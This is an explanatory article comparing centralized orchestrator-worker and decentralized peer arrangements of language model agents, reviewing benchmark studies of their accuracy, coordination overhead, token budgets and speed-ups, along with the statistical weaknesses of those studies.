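# Orchestrator-worker and peer architectures in multi-agent language model systems

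## What orchestrators, workers and peers are

A multi-agent system is a group of language model agents that work on a common task. Two basic arrangements are common. In an orchestrator-worker system, one agent, the orchestrator, splits the task, assigns the parts to workers and combines their results. The workers do not communicate with each other. In a peer system, the agents exchange messages or share a workspace, and no agent directs the others. Researchers often call orchestrator-worker systems centralized and peer systems decentralized.

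Would millions of AI instances work together better under central direction or by acting locally, and can we learn the answer from experiments on small teams? Several writers have published arguments about how large populations of AI copies would organise themselves. The most relevant controlled comparisons use teams of at most nine agents.

### Agents, tokens and context windows

A language model takes in text and continues it. It processes text as tokens, which can be whole words, parts of words or single characters. For Anthropic's Claude models, a token is about 3.5 English characters, according to the company's *Glossary*. Developers usually pay by the token, so token counts are also the usual measure of computing cost.

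The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Apart from what it learned in training, the model can use only what fits in this window, including its instructions, any documents and its own earlier output. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost* gives the window of the company's current flagship models as up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. But models recall details less accurately as the window fills.

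An agent is a large language model (LLM) running in a loop in which it reads, reasons and uses tools until a task is done. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents more briefly as "LLMs autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is an ordinary program, such as a web search or a file reader. The model writes a request, the program runs, and its output goes into the model's context window. The model then reads the longer context and chooses its next step. Each pass through the loop is called a turn.

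Two agents that run the same model have the same weights, the numbers set during training, and therefore the same learned knowledge. But each has its own context window, so their next steps depend on different text if one opens a bank's annual report and the other opens an airline's. Agents with the same instructions also diverge, because models pick each token partly at random. According to Anthropic's glossary, identical inputs may produce different outputs even when a developer sets randomness to zero. If one agent writes a slightly different search query, it gets back different pages, and those pages shape its next query.

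One copy of a model cannot see what another copy has read unless somebody passes the text on. *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (Mieczkowski, Collins and colleagues, 2026) compares teams of language models to networks of computers, in which each machine works from local memory and has only a partial view of the whole. A team therefore has to get the right text to the right copy, a problem that a single agent does not have.

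### One report, six arrangements

Suppose a client wants a report comparing ten companies by revenue, debt and plans for growth. Anthropic illustrates its own research system with a larger task of the same type, finding all the board members of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. Suppose too that the agent reading about Company 7 opens a half-year report and mistakenly records six months of revenue as the full-year figure.

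A single agent makes every decision itself and has everything it has read in one context. When it compares Company 7 with a competitor and finds the figure oddly low, it may notice the mistake, because the page headed "six months to June" is still in its context. By the tenth company, though, the context window may be nearly full. The software around the agent then typically has the model summarise its history and continue from the summary, which may omit the heading. Nobody else checks the work. An agent that rereads and criticises its own draft still counts as a single agent.

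In an independent system, ten agents work in parallel without communicating, and a final step merges their outputs. The developer has divided the companies among them in advance. Each agent sees only its own company, so the agent with the half-year report is the only agent that could catch the error. Much depends on how the final step merges the outputs. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, a study from Google and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) had it join the outputs without comparing them or taking a vote, to isolate what parallel work achieves without correction. Other designs have every agent attempt the whole task and let a judge choose the best answer, which gives the system another chance to catch the mistake.

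An orchestrator divides the work during the run. It reads the client's request, decides which figures the report needs, sends each worker an assignment and writes the final comparison. A worker may go through tens of thousands of tokens of filings and return a summary of one or two thousand, so the orchestrator sees all ten companies, but only in summary. It can catch the mistake by comparing summaries and sending the worker back to check. The mistake is harder to catch if the summary gives a revenue figure without the period it covers.

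The orchestrator can also cause errors. If it does not tell the workers which financial year to use, the ten figures they return may cover different years, and no worker can detect this because none has access to the others' results. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes the orchestrator as an information bottleneck because, when one worker finds something relevant to another's part, the orchestrator has to recognise the connection and pass the information on.

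Peers can share work by messaging each other directly or by using a common store. Kim and colleagues had peers debate in rounds, with every agent able to message every other, until they reached a consensus. Anthropic describes a looser form in which agents read from and write to a common store, such as a database or a folder of files. For the company report, each peer might claim a company on a shared list and post its figures in a shared table. The peer studying Company 7's main competitor can then see the low revenue figure at once and question it. Any peer may catch the mistake, but none is assigned to look for it, and another may already have used the figure to calculate market shares. Two peers may also claim the same company. Finally, somebody has to decide when the report is finished. Anthropic suggests a time limit, a rule that stops the work when no new findings arrive, or one agent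 assigned to decide when the store holds a sufficient answer.

A hybrid system keeps the orchestrator but also lets workers message each other. Chen (2026), in *Async multi-agent orchestration*, a programming guide from Anthropic, builds a small example with one lead and two helpers. Each agent has a tool for sending messages, and an incoming message appears at the end of the recipient's next tool result. Text an agent writes without the tool reaches nobody. In the company report, the worker on the competitor could ask the worker on Company 7 directly about its figure, and the orchestrator would have another chance to catch the error in the summaries. However, there are more messages to read, and two workers may agree on a change without telling the orchestrator.

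A role-based team divides the job by type of work. A researcher collects the figures for all ten companies, an analyst compares them, a writer drafts the report and a reviewer checks it, usually in that order. MetaGPT and ChatDev, which imitate the staff of a software company, are well-known examples. The developer fixes the sequence in advance, and each agent sees mainly what the previous one handed over. Anthropic's *Building multi-agent systems* compares these handoffs to a game of telephone, with the message losing fidelity at every step. The reviewer is the obvious agent to catch the half-year figure, provided that it can open the original filing and has instructions to check reporting periods. A reviewer that receives only the finished report can check whether it is consistent, but may miss a wrong number that fits with the rest of the text.

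Names don't reliably show which arrangement a system uses. The "agent teams" in Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* have a coordinator that assigns work. Osmani's *Claude Code Swarms* uses the same term for a feature of Anthropic's programming agent in which teammates message each other and coordinate through a shared task list. It is safer to classify a system by who assigns the work and which agents can message which others.

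### Passing information and deciding who does what

Kim and colleagues distinguish communication, which is passing messages between agents, from coordination, which is directing what the agents do. For example, "Company 7 had revenue of 4 billion dollars" is communication, while "Leave Company 7 and take Company 8" is coordination, even though it is also sent as a message.

How much agents communicate can differ from how well they coordinate. The independent agents in the example never communicate, yet their work does not overlap, because the developer coordinated it before they started. Ten peers, by contrast, can exchange findings throughout a task while three of them study the same company. A count of messages therefore measures how much agents communicate, but it is poor evidence of how well they coordinate. The two activities are fairly easy to tell apart in an orchestrator-worker system,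 where the orchestrator sends out assignments and the workers send back findings. They are harder to tell apart in a debate among peers, where one message may report a figure, dispute another and propose what to examine next.

### What the studies measure

Multi-agent systems are compared with a single-agent baseline, the result of one agent on the same task. Gains over this baseline can be absolute or relative, and the two are easy to confuse. If one agent solves 40 of 100 tasks and a team solves 50, the absolute gain is 10 percentage points and the relative gain is 25%. Kim and colleagues report relative gains, which look large when the baseline is low.

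Coordination overhead is the extra turns, messages or tokens that a team uses compared with one agent. Kim and colleagues calculate it as

overhead = (team's amount − single agent's amount) ÷ single agent's amount × 100%.

An overhead figure means little without its unit, because sources measure overhead differently. A team that takes 35 turns where one agent takes 10 has an overhead of 250%. Their percentages follow from counts of turns, although their text also describes them as message exchanges and token budgets. Mieczkowski and colleagues count messages and idle rounds, in which agents communicate without completing any task. In Anthropic's guidance, overhead is the tokens used to repeat the same context for several agents, to send messages and to write summaries for handoffs.

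Two measures of error have similar names. The task-level error ratio is the team's share of failed tasks divided by the single agent's share. If the single agent fails 40% of tasks and the team fails 50%, the ratio is 1.25. A ratio above 1 means that the team fails more often. Because no team can fail more than 100% of its tasks, the ratio cannot exceed 2.5 when the single agent fails 40%.

Trace-level error amplification estimates extra work rather than counting failed tasks, so it has no such ceiling. A trace is the record of a run, including its messages, tool calls and results. Kim and colleagues use the tokens in these records to estimate how much extra work coordination failures cause, with the single agent set at 1. A value of 5 therefore does not mean five times as many wrong reports. They also use one value per arrangement across all their test tasks, so the measure cannot show whether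 errors spread further in some kinds of task, such as financial research, than in others, such as programming.

Speed-up is the time one agent needs divided by the time the team needs. If one agent takes 60 minutes on the company report and five agents take 20, the speed-up is 3. Speed-up measures only waiting time. The five agents worked for up to 100 agent-minutes in total, and their report may be better or worse than the single agent's.

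### Why budgets have to be stated

Ten agents can read more pages and write more drafts than one agent if each gets the same number of turns. If the ten produce a better report, either the arrangement or the additional computation may be the reason. A single agent given the same total computation could have opened more filings or checked its table twice.

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a single agent and a team the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens used for intermediate reasoning, excluding prompts and final answers. With a budget of 12,000, a single agent can use all the tokens on one train of thought. In their main team design, a planner breaks the question into steps, and if there are six steps, each worker gets 2,000 tokens.

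They also offer a theoretical reason to expect little from the split itself. Let *Y* be the correct answer, *C* the full context available to a single agent, and *M* the messages that a team produces from that context. Then

*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*),

where *I* stands for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality, a standard result of information theory: processing can lose information about the answer and cannot add any. The proof for error rates is intuitive. An agent that has *C* could write the messages itself and then answer from them exactly as the team would. Its lowest achievable error rate is therefore no higher than the team's. In the company report, the words "six months to June" are in *C*, and if they are missing from *M*, no amount of skill at the receiving end will restore them.

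The argument assumes an ideal reader of *C*, but real models use long contexts imperfectly. Tran and Kiela accept this and model poor use of context as a degraded version of *C*. The inequality does not rank a team's messages against that degraded version, so a team that filters its material well could do better than the single agent. The proof also assumes that all messages derive from text the single agent has. In research tasks, workers that search the web separately may retrieve pages the single agent never opened, and then the inequality does not apply.

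"Equal budgets" can mean several things. Kim and colleagues matched the maximum total number of iterations by giving each team member fewer rounds and the single agent proportionally more, and they also report matched totals of reasoning tokens. Under a fixed token total, every turn a team uses for coordination leaves fewer tokens for the task. Tran and Kiela's budget excludes prompts, so a team can repeat the same instructions in ten context windows without using any of its budget. Matching by elapsed time would favour teams, since their members can work simultaneously.

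Comparing systems with unequal token budgets is still useful to a client who will pay five times as much for a better report and wants to know whether the more expensive system produces one, whatever the cause. Researchers who want to know whether the arrangement of agents helps need the budgets to match. This matters a good deal for very large populations of AI instances, because a gain that comes from using more tokens might appear both under an orchestrator and among peers, in which case it wouldn't be evidence for either arrangement.

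## Five ways of organising agents compared on the same tasks

Kim and colleagues made the most direct comparison of centralized and decentralized teams by giving a single agent and four kinds of team the same tasks, tools and prompts. The first version of their paper, from December 2025, covered 180 configurations, each of which is one model in one arrangement on one benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule). The revised version adds two benchmarks and covers 260 configurations. The first version found a penalty for coordination overhead on tasks with many tools, but this is no longer statistically significant on the larger set.

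The nine models were three each from OpenAI (GPT-5 nano, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5), Google (Gemini 2.0 Flash, 2.5 Flash and 2.5 Pro) and Anthropic (Claude Sonnet 3.7, 4 and 4.5). Newer models have superseded all of them. Anthropic deprecated Sonnet 3.7 before the two added benchmarks were run, so there are 260 configurations instead of 270.

Finance Agent has 50 questions that a junior analyst might get. BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require information from several web pages, WorkBench has office jobs such as managing email and calendars, and PlanCraft has crafting puzzles from the game Minecraft. Kim and colleagues used 100 tasks from each of these three. SWE-bench Verified has real software issues and Terminal-Bench has command-line jobs. Both are expensive to run, so they used only 20 tasks from each. Each team had three workers or three peers, plus an orchestrator if the design included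 one.

### Large gains in finance and large losses in planning

The table gives the average share of tasks solved, with the change relative to the single agent in brackets.

| Benchmark | Single agent | Orchestrator-worker | Peers | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (+80.8%) | 60.9% (+74.5%) | about 55% (+57%) |
| Web browsing | 31.8% | 31.9% (+0.2%) | 34.7% (+9.2%) | about 21% (−35%) |
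| Office tasks | 62.9% | 62.1% (−1.2%) | 66.4% (+5.6%) | about 56% (−11%) |
| Sequential planning | 56.8% | 28.2% (−50.3%) | 33.2% (−41.5%) | 17.0% (−70.0%) |
| Software engineering | 52.2% | 50.6% (−3.1%) | 49.4% (−5.4%) | 44.4% (−14.9%) |
| Terminal tasks | 34.4% | 27.8% (−19.2%) | 32.2% (−6.5%) | 35.0% (+1.7%) |

Compared with the single agent, hybrid teams scored 73.1% higher in finance, 39.1% lower in planning and fairly close to the same on the other benchmarks. Across all four team designs and six benchmarks, the average change was −0.3%. The published interval of −58.7% to +77.2% describes the spread of the results rather than the uncertainty in the average. Finance accounts for nearly all of the gains. The average change across the other 20 combinations of team design and benchmark is about −15%.

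Kim and colleagues explain the contrast with records of individual runs. In finance, a single agent searched the web for merger news, then searched company filings, and spent its remaining turns following one lead after another, so its research was too narrow. In the centralized team, one worker handled regulation and news, another the filings, and a third assessed the effect on operations. The orchestrator then combined their findings. The parts of the question were separate enough for three agents to work on them at once.

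A single agent can craft a diorite wall in PlanCraft in three steps: look up the recipe, move six blocks of diorite into the grid, and craft. The centralized team assigned one agent to research the recipe, although the lookup is instantaneous, and another to check the inventory, although every agent could already see it. Only the third agent did necessary work. Each crafting step also depends on the state left by the previous one, so the other agents could do little in the meantime.

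This explanation is plausible, but it rests on chosen examples, and nobody varied how divisible a task was while holding the rest constant. The study's task complexity score does not help, because finance and planning score almost the same (0.407 and 0.419) and the scores take into account how badly teams did.

Coordination also explains only part of the centralized team's 80.8% gain on the finance tasks. Independent teams, whose agents did not communicate, gained 57%, or roughly 70% of that improvement. Compared with the independent teams' score, an orchestrator added about eight percentage points and peer debate about six.

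The choice between an orchestrator and peers made much less difference than the task. Peers solved more tasks on four benchmarks and orchestrator-worker teams solved more on two. The widest gap was five percentage points, in planning. On average across the six benchmarks, peers solved about 46% of tasks, orchestrator-worker teams 44% and single agents 45.5%. In finance, orchestrator-worker teams led by two points, or about one question in 50.

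### What coordination cost

Kim and colleagues also measured how the teams worked. Their figures for each arrangement are below, with a task-level error ratio calculated from their success rates.

| | Single agent | Independent | Orchestrator-worker | Peers | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 46.6% | 37.0% | 46.3% | 47.7% | 45.2% |
| Turns per task | 7.2 | 11.4 | 27.7 | 26.1 | 44.3 |
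| Overhead in turns | 0% | 58% | 285% | 263% | 515% |
| Redundancy | 0 | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Trace-level error amplification | 1.0 | 17.2 | 4.4 | 7.8 | 5.1 |
| Task-level error ratio | 1 | 1.18 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 1.03 |
| Successes per 1,000 tokens | 67.7 | 42.4 | 21.5 | 23.9 | 13.6 |

According to the caption, these figures cover all six benchmarks, but the single agent's 46.6% is its average on the original four. On all six it solved 45.5%. Redundancy measures duplicated work. The paper defines it in one place as the similarity of the agents' outputs and in another as the share of subtasks that several agents performed. It was somewhat lower with an orchestrator than with peers, as one would expect when a single agent assigns the work.

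The two communicating arrangements took nearly four times as many turns as one agent and had almost the same success rate. The hybrid took six times as many turns and did slightly worse.

It is unclear how the teams could take so many extra turns under matched budgets. The appendix lists a limit of 10 iterations for the single agent. Three peers, each with three iterations in each of three debate rounds, could use 27. Three workers, each with three iterations in each of five rounds, could use 45, not counting the orchestrator's steps. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) classes the matching of iterations as approximate in *PACE*, an audit of how nine multi-agent studies account for computing resources.

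The token figures have a similar problem. The paper reports the same average of 4,800 reasoning tokens per trial for every arrangement. Teams and single agents that use the same number of tokens and solve the same share of tasks should have nearly equal success per 1,000 tokens, but the single agent's figure is about three times the centralized team's. The gap might be explained if the efficiency figure counts prompts and messages as well as reasoning, but then the centralized team used about three times as many tokens in total. The absolute values are also hard to interpret. Solving 46.6% of tasks at 4,800 tokens each gives about 0.1 successes per 1,000 tokens, far below the reported 67.7.

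Teams fell far behind in planning even though extra turns would favour them, which makes those losses more convincing. Their gains in finance are less convincing because a single agent with 27 or 45 iterations might have followed more leads.

Kim and colleagues fit a formula to the relation between team size and turns:

*T* = 2.72 × (*n* + 0.5)^1.724,

where *T* is the number of turns and *n* the number of agents. Because the exponent is well above 1, doubling a team roughly triples the turns. The fit looks tight, with an *R*² of 0.974, but it uses averages for each arrangement and most of the teams had three or four agents. At *n* = 3 the formula gives about 24 turns, while three independent agents took 11.4 and three peers took 26.1. The formula therefore mixes the effect of adding agents with the effect of having them communicate. Kim and colleagues extend it to 69 turns for six agents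 and 157 for ten, and it is a weaker guide still to much larger teams.

In a separate test with up to nine agents, teams running Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. With the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, peer teams did best with fewer agents, and centralized teams improved little beyond five.

### Whether an orchestrator contains errors

Kim and colleagues report a trace-level error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams and 4.4 for centralized teams, the best-known numbers in the study. They take these as evidence that an orchestrator catches mistakes before they reach the final output, but the numbers estimate extra work rather than how often tasks fail. Failure rates differed much less. Independent teams failed 1.18 times as often as a single agent, centralized teams 1.01 times as often, and peer teams 0.98 times as often. The paper gives a range of about 1.1 to 1.3 for this task-level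 ratio, but by its own average success rates, only independent teams fall within it.

The averages also hide far larger differences between tasks. The ratio is 0.57 in finance and 1.66 in planning for a centralized team, and 0.60 and 1.55 for peers. Whether a team failed more or less often than one agent depended mostly on the task, and having an orchestrator made little difference on either benchmark.

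Trace-level amplification did not significantly predict success in the paper's statistical model either, whether alone (*p* = 0.658) or in combination with the number of tools (*p* = 0.332). This is only weak evidence against an effect. The model includes five coordination measures, each with a single value per arrangement, and the number of agents, which also depends on the arrangement. Five arrangements provide too few contrasts to separate the effects of these six quantities reliably.

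The breakdown by type of error is more informative, and it slightly favours an orchestrator. The rate at which agents failed to use information they had already established was 15.8% to 25.2% at baseline, 8.3% with an orchestrator and 11.2% among peers. Contradictions fell from 12.3–18.7% to 9.1% with an orchestrator and 11.5% among peers. Coordination failures, such as misread messages and conflicting assignments, occurred at rates of 1.8% in centralized teams, 3.2% among peers and 12.4% in hybrids. These figures fit the idea that an agent reading every summary will notice what is missing. But peers did slightly better on finished tasks.

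### The 45% baseline

Kim and colleagues conclude that teams stop helping once a single agent solves about 45% of the tasks. The idea is sensible, since an agent that already succeeds most of the time leaves less to improve, while messages and summaries cost the same as before. The figure comes from a regression, a formula that predicts each configuration's success from properties of the model, the task and the team. If *z* is the single agent's success rate, measured in standard deviations above or below the mean, then the terms for adding agents are

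0.040 − 0.236*z*.

They cancel at *z* = 0.17, which corresponds to a success rate of about 45%. The first coefficient is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from −0.074 to 0.155. Even if 0.236 were exact, the crossing point could lie between 0.31 standard deviations below the mean and 0.66 above it.

The claim that teams help less as the baseline rises rests on the second coefficient. Its *p*-value is 0.004 if all 260 configurations count as independent observations, but they are not independent because dozens of them share the same tasks. The *p*-value rises to 0.105 when Kim and colleagues group the results by benchmark, and to 0.084 when they instead correct for testing 19 coefficients at once. The term that remains significant after both checks is the single agent's success rate by itself. Its coefficient of 0.250 means only that teams score higher where single agents score higher. Kim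 and colleagues nevertheless present it as confirmation that the benefit of coordination fades.

The full model explains 37.3% of the variation in success among configurations not used to fit it (*R*² = 0.373). A much simpler model, with only the language model's general ability, the number of tools and the number of agents, explains 36.0%. The full model's 16 additional terms, including all the measures of coordination, add 1.3 percentage points. The full model does worse than the simple one on the Akaike information criterion, which penalises extra terms (−236.3 against −238.8, where lower is better).

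Kim and colleagues also report that their predictive model picks the best arrangement for 87% of held-out configurations from the same six benchmarks, compared with 20% for a random choice. For three newer language models on web browsing, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, it wrongly picked the hybrid each time. GPT-5.2 solved 45% of tasks alone and 48% in its best team, while Gemini 3 Pro went from 36% to 50% and Gemini 3 Flash from 34% to 48%. The two models with lower baselines gained more, as the rule predicts. Orchestrators and peers tied when the agents used GPT-5.2, peers won with Gemini 3 Pro, and the orchestrator won with Gemini 3 Flash.

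In a further check on the software and terminal tasks, the 45% rule correctly predicted whether the best of the four teams would beat the single agent in 15 of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. However, each combination had only 20 tasks, so the typical 95% interval extends 20 percentage points either way, and five of the 15 correct predictions depend on a difference of a single task. Choosing the best of four teams after seeing the results also makes a gain more likely, whereas a developer has to choose beforehand. In the nine combinations with a single-agent baseline below 45%, the centralized team and the peers each won five, tied two and lost two. In the seven with a baseline of 45% or more, the centralized team lost all seven and the peers lost six. The results are stronger evidence against using teams where a single agent is already strong than for expecting gains where it is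 weak.

Yang and Shi (2026) point out in *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* that low baselines and large gains tend to appear together even when no real relation exists, because when the single agent scores too low by chance, the team's apparent gain rises. In their simulations of an 18-cell experiment with no true effect, an analysis that compared gains with their own baselines still found a significant decline in gains as baselines rose about 20% of the time.

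Yang and Shi also tested the rule on new tasks and, in part, on newer models. In these tasks an agent handles a simulated customer of an airline, a shop or a telephone company and must follow the company's policy. The centralized team had an orchestrator that spoke to the customer, an agent that operated the database and an adviser on policy. Yang and Shi registered their plan in advance and ran about 7,950 conversations with six smaller models, including Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and two sizes of Qwen3.5. They capped the tokens a team could write at four times what a fairly long single-agent conversation used.

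The team did worse than the single agent in 12 of the 13 combinations that passed the technical checks and tied in the other. On average it solved 28 percentage points fewer tasks (95% interval 12 to 44). In the two combinations where the single agent's success rate was clearly below 45%, where the rule predicts that a team will help, success fell from 32.7% to 19.3% and from 34.0% to 12.0%. Many teams ran out of tokens, but removing the cap at best let them match the single agent, using 5.5 times its typical number of tokens. The policy adviser did not measurably reduce wrongful changes to the database.

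However, the team in this experiment was seriously flawed because its orchestrator could not see the definitions of the tools it ordered another agent to use. When ordered to change the database, the database agent followed the order exactly only a quarter of the time. A repair raised that rate to 72% in a small trial, but Yang and Shi did not rerun the experiment. Their results show how badly a centralized team can do when the orchestrator lacks knowledge that its workers have, but they are a weaker test of the 45% rule and include no peer teams.

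Other work also casts doubt on the idea that weak agents benefit most. In *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), adding agents first raised and then lowered accuracy for larger models such as Llama 3.1 70B, while models with seven or eight billion parameters got worse. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a three-role team with two to three times the computing budget scored 0.739, the same as a single agent. *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy* (2026) offers a theoretical reason why gains fade. Each added layer of a hierarchy moves accuracy towards a fixed limit, so there is less to gain near that limit. The argument does not place the limit at 45% or any other particular figure.

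The 45% figure is therefore of little use for current models. A stronger model will pass it on many of the original study's tasks and may fall below it on harder ones. It is still sensible to start by measuring how well one agent does on the task, and a high score is a good reason not to build a team.

### Stronger workers or a stronger orchestrator

Kim and colleagues found that centralized teams did better at web browsing when the workers, rather than the orchestrator, ran the stronger model, even though the orchestrator's decisions affect every agent. With GPT-5 as the orchestrator and GPT-5 nano as the workers, the team solved 19% of tasks, and with the roles reversed it solved 21%. The same reversal raised success from 37% to 42% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 3.7, and from 18% to 23% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.0 Flash.

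All three pairs differ in the same direction, but on 100 tasks a difference of two to five points could easily be chance. The result is also narrow because in web browsing the workers find and read the pages, and an orchestrator cannot recover a fact that no worker returned. The order might well be different when dividing the task is the hard part.

Across seven centralized teams that mixed strong and weak models, success averaged 12.6 points lower than when every agent ran the stronger model, while mixed peer teams averaged two points higher. One centralized team, with a weak Claude orchestrator and strong workers, may be an exception, depending on which baseline is right. It scored 42%. A figure caption in the paper gives 32% for the all-strong team, which would make mixing a large improvement, but the results table implies 43%, which would make it a slight loss.

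### Arrangements between the two extremes

Central direction and peer coordination can also be combined in a single task. In *Degrees of Freedom in Multi-Agent Coordination*, Peng, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested 15 settings between full central control and none, all with the same model, Qwen3-Next-80B, and the same five agents. The centralized system, MetaAgent, plans the work, selects workers and reviews their results. In the decentralized system, AgentNet, the agent holding a piece of work decides whether to do it, split it or forward it to another agent.

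A number *d* sets the arrangement. At *d* = 0 the whole task goes to the centralized system, and at *d* = 1 it all goes to the decentralized one. At every value in between, a coordinator first splits the task and then sends each piece to one system or the other at random. Up to *d* = 0.5 the pieces are small, and each goes to the decentralized system with probability 2*d*. Above 0.5 the pieces are larger and the probability is 2*d* − 1.

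| Tasks | Fully central (*d* = 0) | Split, almost all central (*d* = 0.0001) | Best intermediate setting | Fully peer (*d* = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBH reasoning puzzles | 21.7% | 75.0% | 88.7% | 95.3% |
| AIME competition mathematics | 61.9% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 48.1% |
| MMLU-Pro exam questions, after practice on BBH | 66.2% | 82.4% | 85.6% | 84.1% |
| MMLU-Pro, after practice on MMLU-Pro | 70.5% | 83.9% | 84.8% | 64.3% |
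| R-Bench-T graduate-level questions | 55.8% | 63.3% | 73.0% | 55.4% |
| SMFR multi-step problems | 24.3% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 4.2% |

An intermediate setting had the highest average in five of the six rows, but the second column of results suggests that the gains may come mainly from splitting the task, not from mixing central and peer control. At *d* = 0.0001, each piece has a 0.02% chance of going to the peers, so nearly all the work stays in the centralized system. The main change from *d* = 0 is that the coordinator has split the task. That step alone accounts for most of the rise from full central control to the best setting in four of the six rows, and for all of it on SMFR. Peng and colleagues caution that their results don't show that mixing causes the gains. The best result in the first MMLU-Pro row, at *d* = 0.5, comes from a coordinator that splits the questions and hands every piece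 to peers.

The advantage of the intermediate settings is also somewhat inflated, because the best of 13 will tend to beat the two endpoints by chance. On AIME, the lead over full central control is 4.8 points, or about four problems out of 90, over three runs. On BBH, the peers clearly beat the centralized system, but its score of 21.7% is so low that it seems likely there was a fault in how it handled those questions. The two endpoint systems also differ in their prompts, planning limits and randomness settings, so any difference in their scores partly reflects implementation.

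Peng and colleagues report no single-agent baseline, so their results can't show whether any of these settings beats one agent working alone. The results do separate two decisions that an orchestrator usually makes together, how to divide the work and who then controls the pieces. Having one agent divide the work at the start helped on most of these tasks, but the best choice of who should control the pieces varied by task.

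## How much faster teams work when tasks are assigned or self-chosen

How a team divides its work also affects how long the work takes. Five agents could in principle finish a job in a fifth of the time one agent needs, but some steps have to wait for others, and coordinating takes time. Computer scientists have formulas for both kinds of delay in networks of machines. Mieczkowski and colleagues tested whether teams of language models are limited in similar ways, and compared teams that received their tasks in advance with teams that chose their own.

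### Limits from waiting and from coordination

Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, gives the greatest possible speed-up when agents can share only part of a job:

*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*),

where *S* is the speed-up, *p* the fraction of the work that agents can do at the same time, and *s* the number of agents. Suppose the report on ten companies takes one agent 100 minutes, and 10 of those go on choosing the figures and writing the conclusion, which only one agent can do. Five agents cut the other 90 minutes to 18, so the report takes 28 minutes and the speed-up is 3.57. With *p* = 0.5, five agents reach at most 1.67, and with *p* = 0.2 only 1.19. Even an unlimited number of agents could not exceed 10 when *p* is 0.9, 2 when it is 0.5, or 1.25 when it is 0.2.

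These limits apply to a job of fixed size. If a larger team takes on a larger job, such as a hundred companies instead of ten, and the unshared part still takes 10 minutes, the speed-up can keep rising. This is known as Gustafson's law.

Amdahl's law ignores the time agents spend coordinating. The universal scalability law, from the computer scientist Neil Gunther, includes it:

*S* = *N* ÷ (1 + *a*(*N* − 1) + *bN*(*N* − 1)).

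Here *N* is the number of agents, *a* is the fraction of the work they must do one at a time, and *b* is the extra work needed to keep each pair of agents consistent. If *b* is zero, the formula reduces to Amdahl's law with *a* = 1 − *p*. Otherwise the last term grows roughly with the square of *N*, while the numerator grows in proportion to *N*. Past a certain size, each new agent adds more coordination than useful work, and the team slows down.

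The speed-up peaks at *N* = √((1 − *a*)/*b*). With the illustrative values *a* = 0.05 and *b* = 0.001, the peak is a speed-up of 9 with about 31 agents. With 100 agents the speed-up would be only 6.3, and 950 agents would be no faster than one. Without the last term, the speed-up would keep rising towards 20. Mieczkowski and colleagues leave testing the law on language model teams to future work.

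The last term counts pairs of agents, so large groups of peers seem to be at a disadvantage. An orchestrator with *n* workers needs *n* links. If *n* peers can all message each other, they have *n*(*n* − 1)/2 links, which is 10 for five peers, 4,950 for a hundred and about 500 billion for a million. But peers don't have to use every link, and a shared task list can replace many of them. The orchestrator's links all lead to one context window. If each worker returns a 1,000-token summary, the summaries from a thousand workers fill a window of a million tokens.

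### Twenty programming tasks, assigned or claimed

Mieczkowski and colleagues gave teams of one to five agents 20 small programming tasks. Each task was to write one Python function in its own file, with a precise specification and ready-made tests. Together the functions made up a mathematics library, a sales data analysis or a graphics library. In the highly parallel version, 18 of the 20 functions were independent. In the mixed version, 10 functions formed a chain in which each depended on the one before it, and in the highly serial version the chain had 16 functions. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2.

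In every round, each agent saw a list of the tasks with their status and owner. It could then edit files, run the tests, send messages or mark a task as complete. The agents received their tasks before the run began in one experiment and claimed tasks themselves in the other.

| | Tasks assigned in advance | Tasks claimed by the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Median speed-up | 1.36 | 0.88 |
| Median number of failed tests during a run | 4 | 19 |
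| Median excess of token cost over speed-up | 0.02 | 1.17 |
| Median wait for the slowest agent, per round | 2.64 seconds | 1.42 seconds |

A speed-up of 0.88 means the typical self-organised team took about 14% longer than a single agent. Teams with assigned tasks were faster with all three models.

Their speed-ups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts, with highly parallel tasks gaining the most and highly serial tasks almost nothing. The average speed-up on the parallel tasks was 2.19, compared with the law's limits of 1.82 for two agents and 3.57 for five. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash fell short of the limit, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 was not below it by a statistically significant amount. The law sets the limit slightly too low here because it assumes that everyone else waits during the serial part, whereas one agent could work through the chain while the others wrote independent functions.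 If every function took equally long, five agents could have finished the parallel version five times as fast as one.

Self-organised teams lost time in several ways. In one run, all three agents claimed the same first task, a function for formatting numbers. One planned to round to two decimal places and another to three. Agents also replaced files that teammates had written in earlier rounds and started functions whose dependencies weren't ready. The paper describes agents silently overwriting each other's simultaneous edits, but according to its appendix, a lock on each file rejected the second edit, so many of these clashes probably wasted a turn without destroying any work. Cursor, the maker of a code editor, also had trouble with locks in larger teams of equal agents.

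The tests failed during the runs, so the failures do not show that the finished code was worse. An agent that ran the tests got results for the whole project, and more frequent testing could also have raised the number of failures. The experiment has no good measure of final quality, because a run counted as successful once the agents had marked all twenty tasks complete, whether or not the tests passed.

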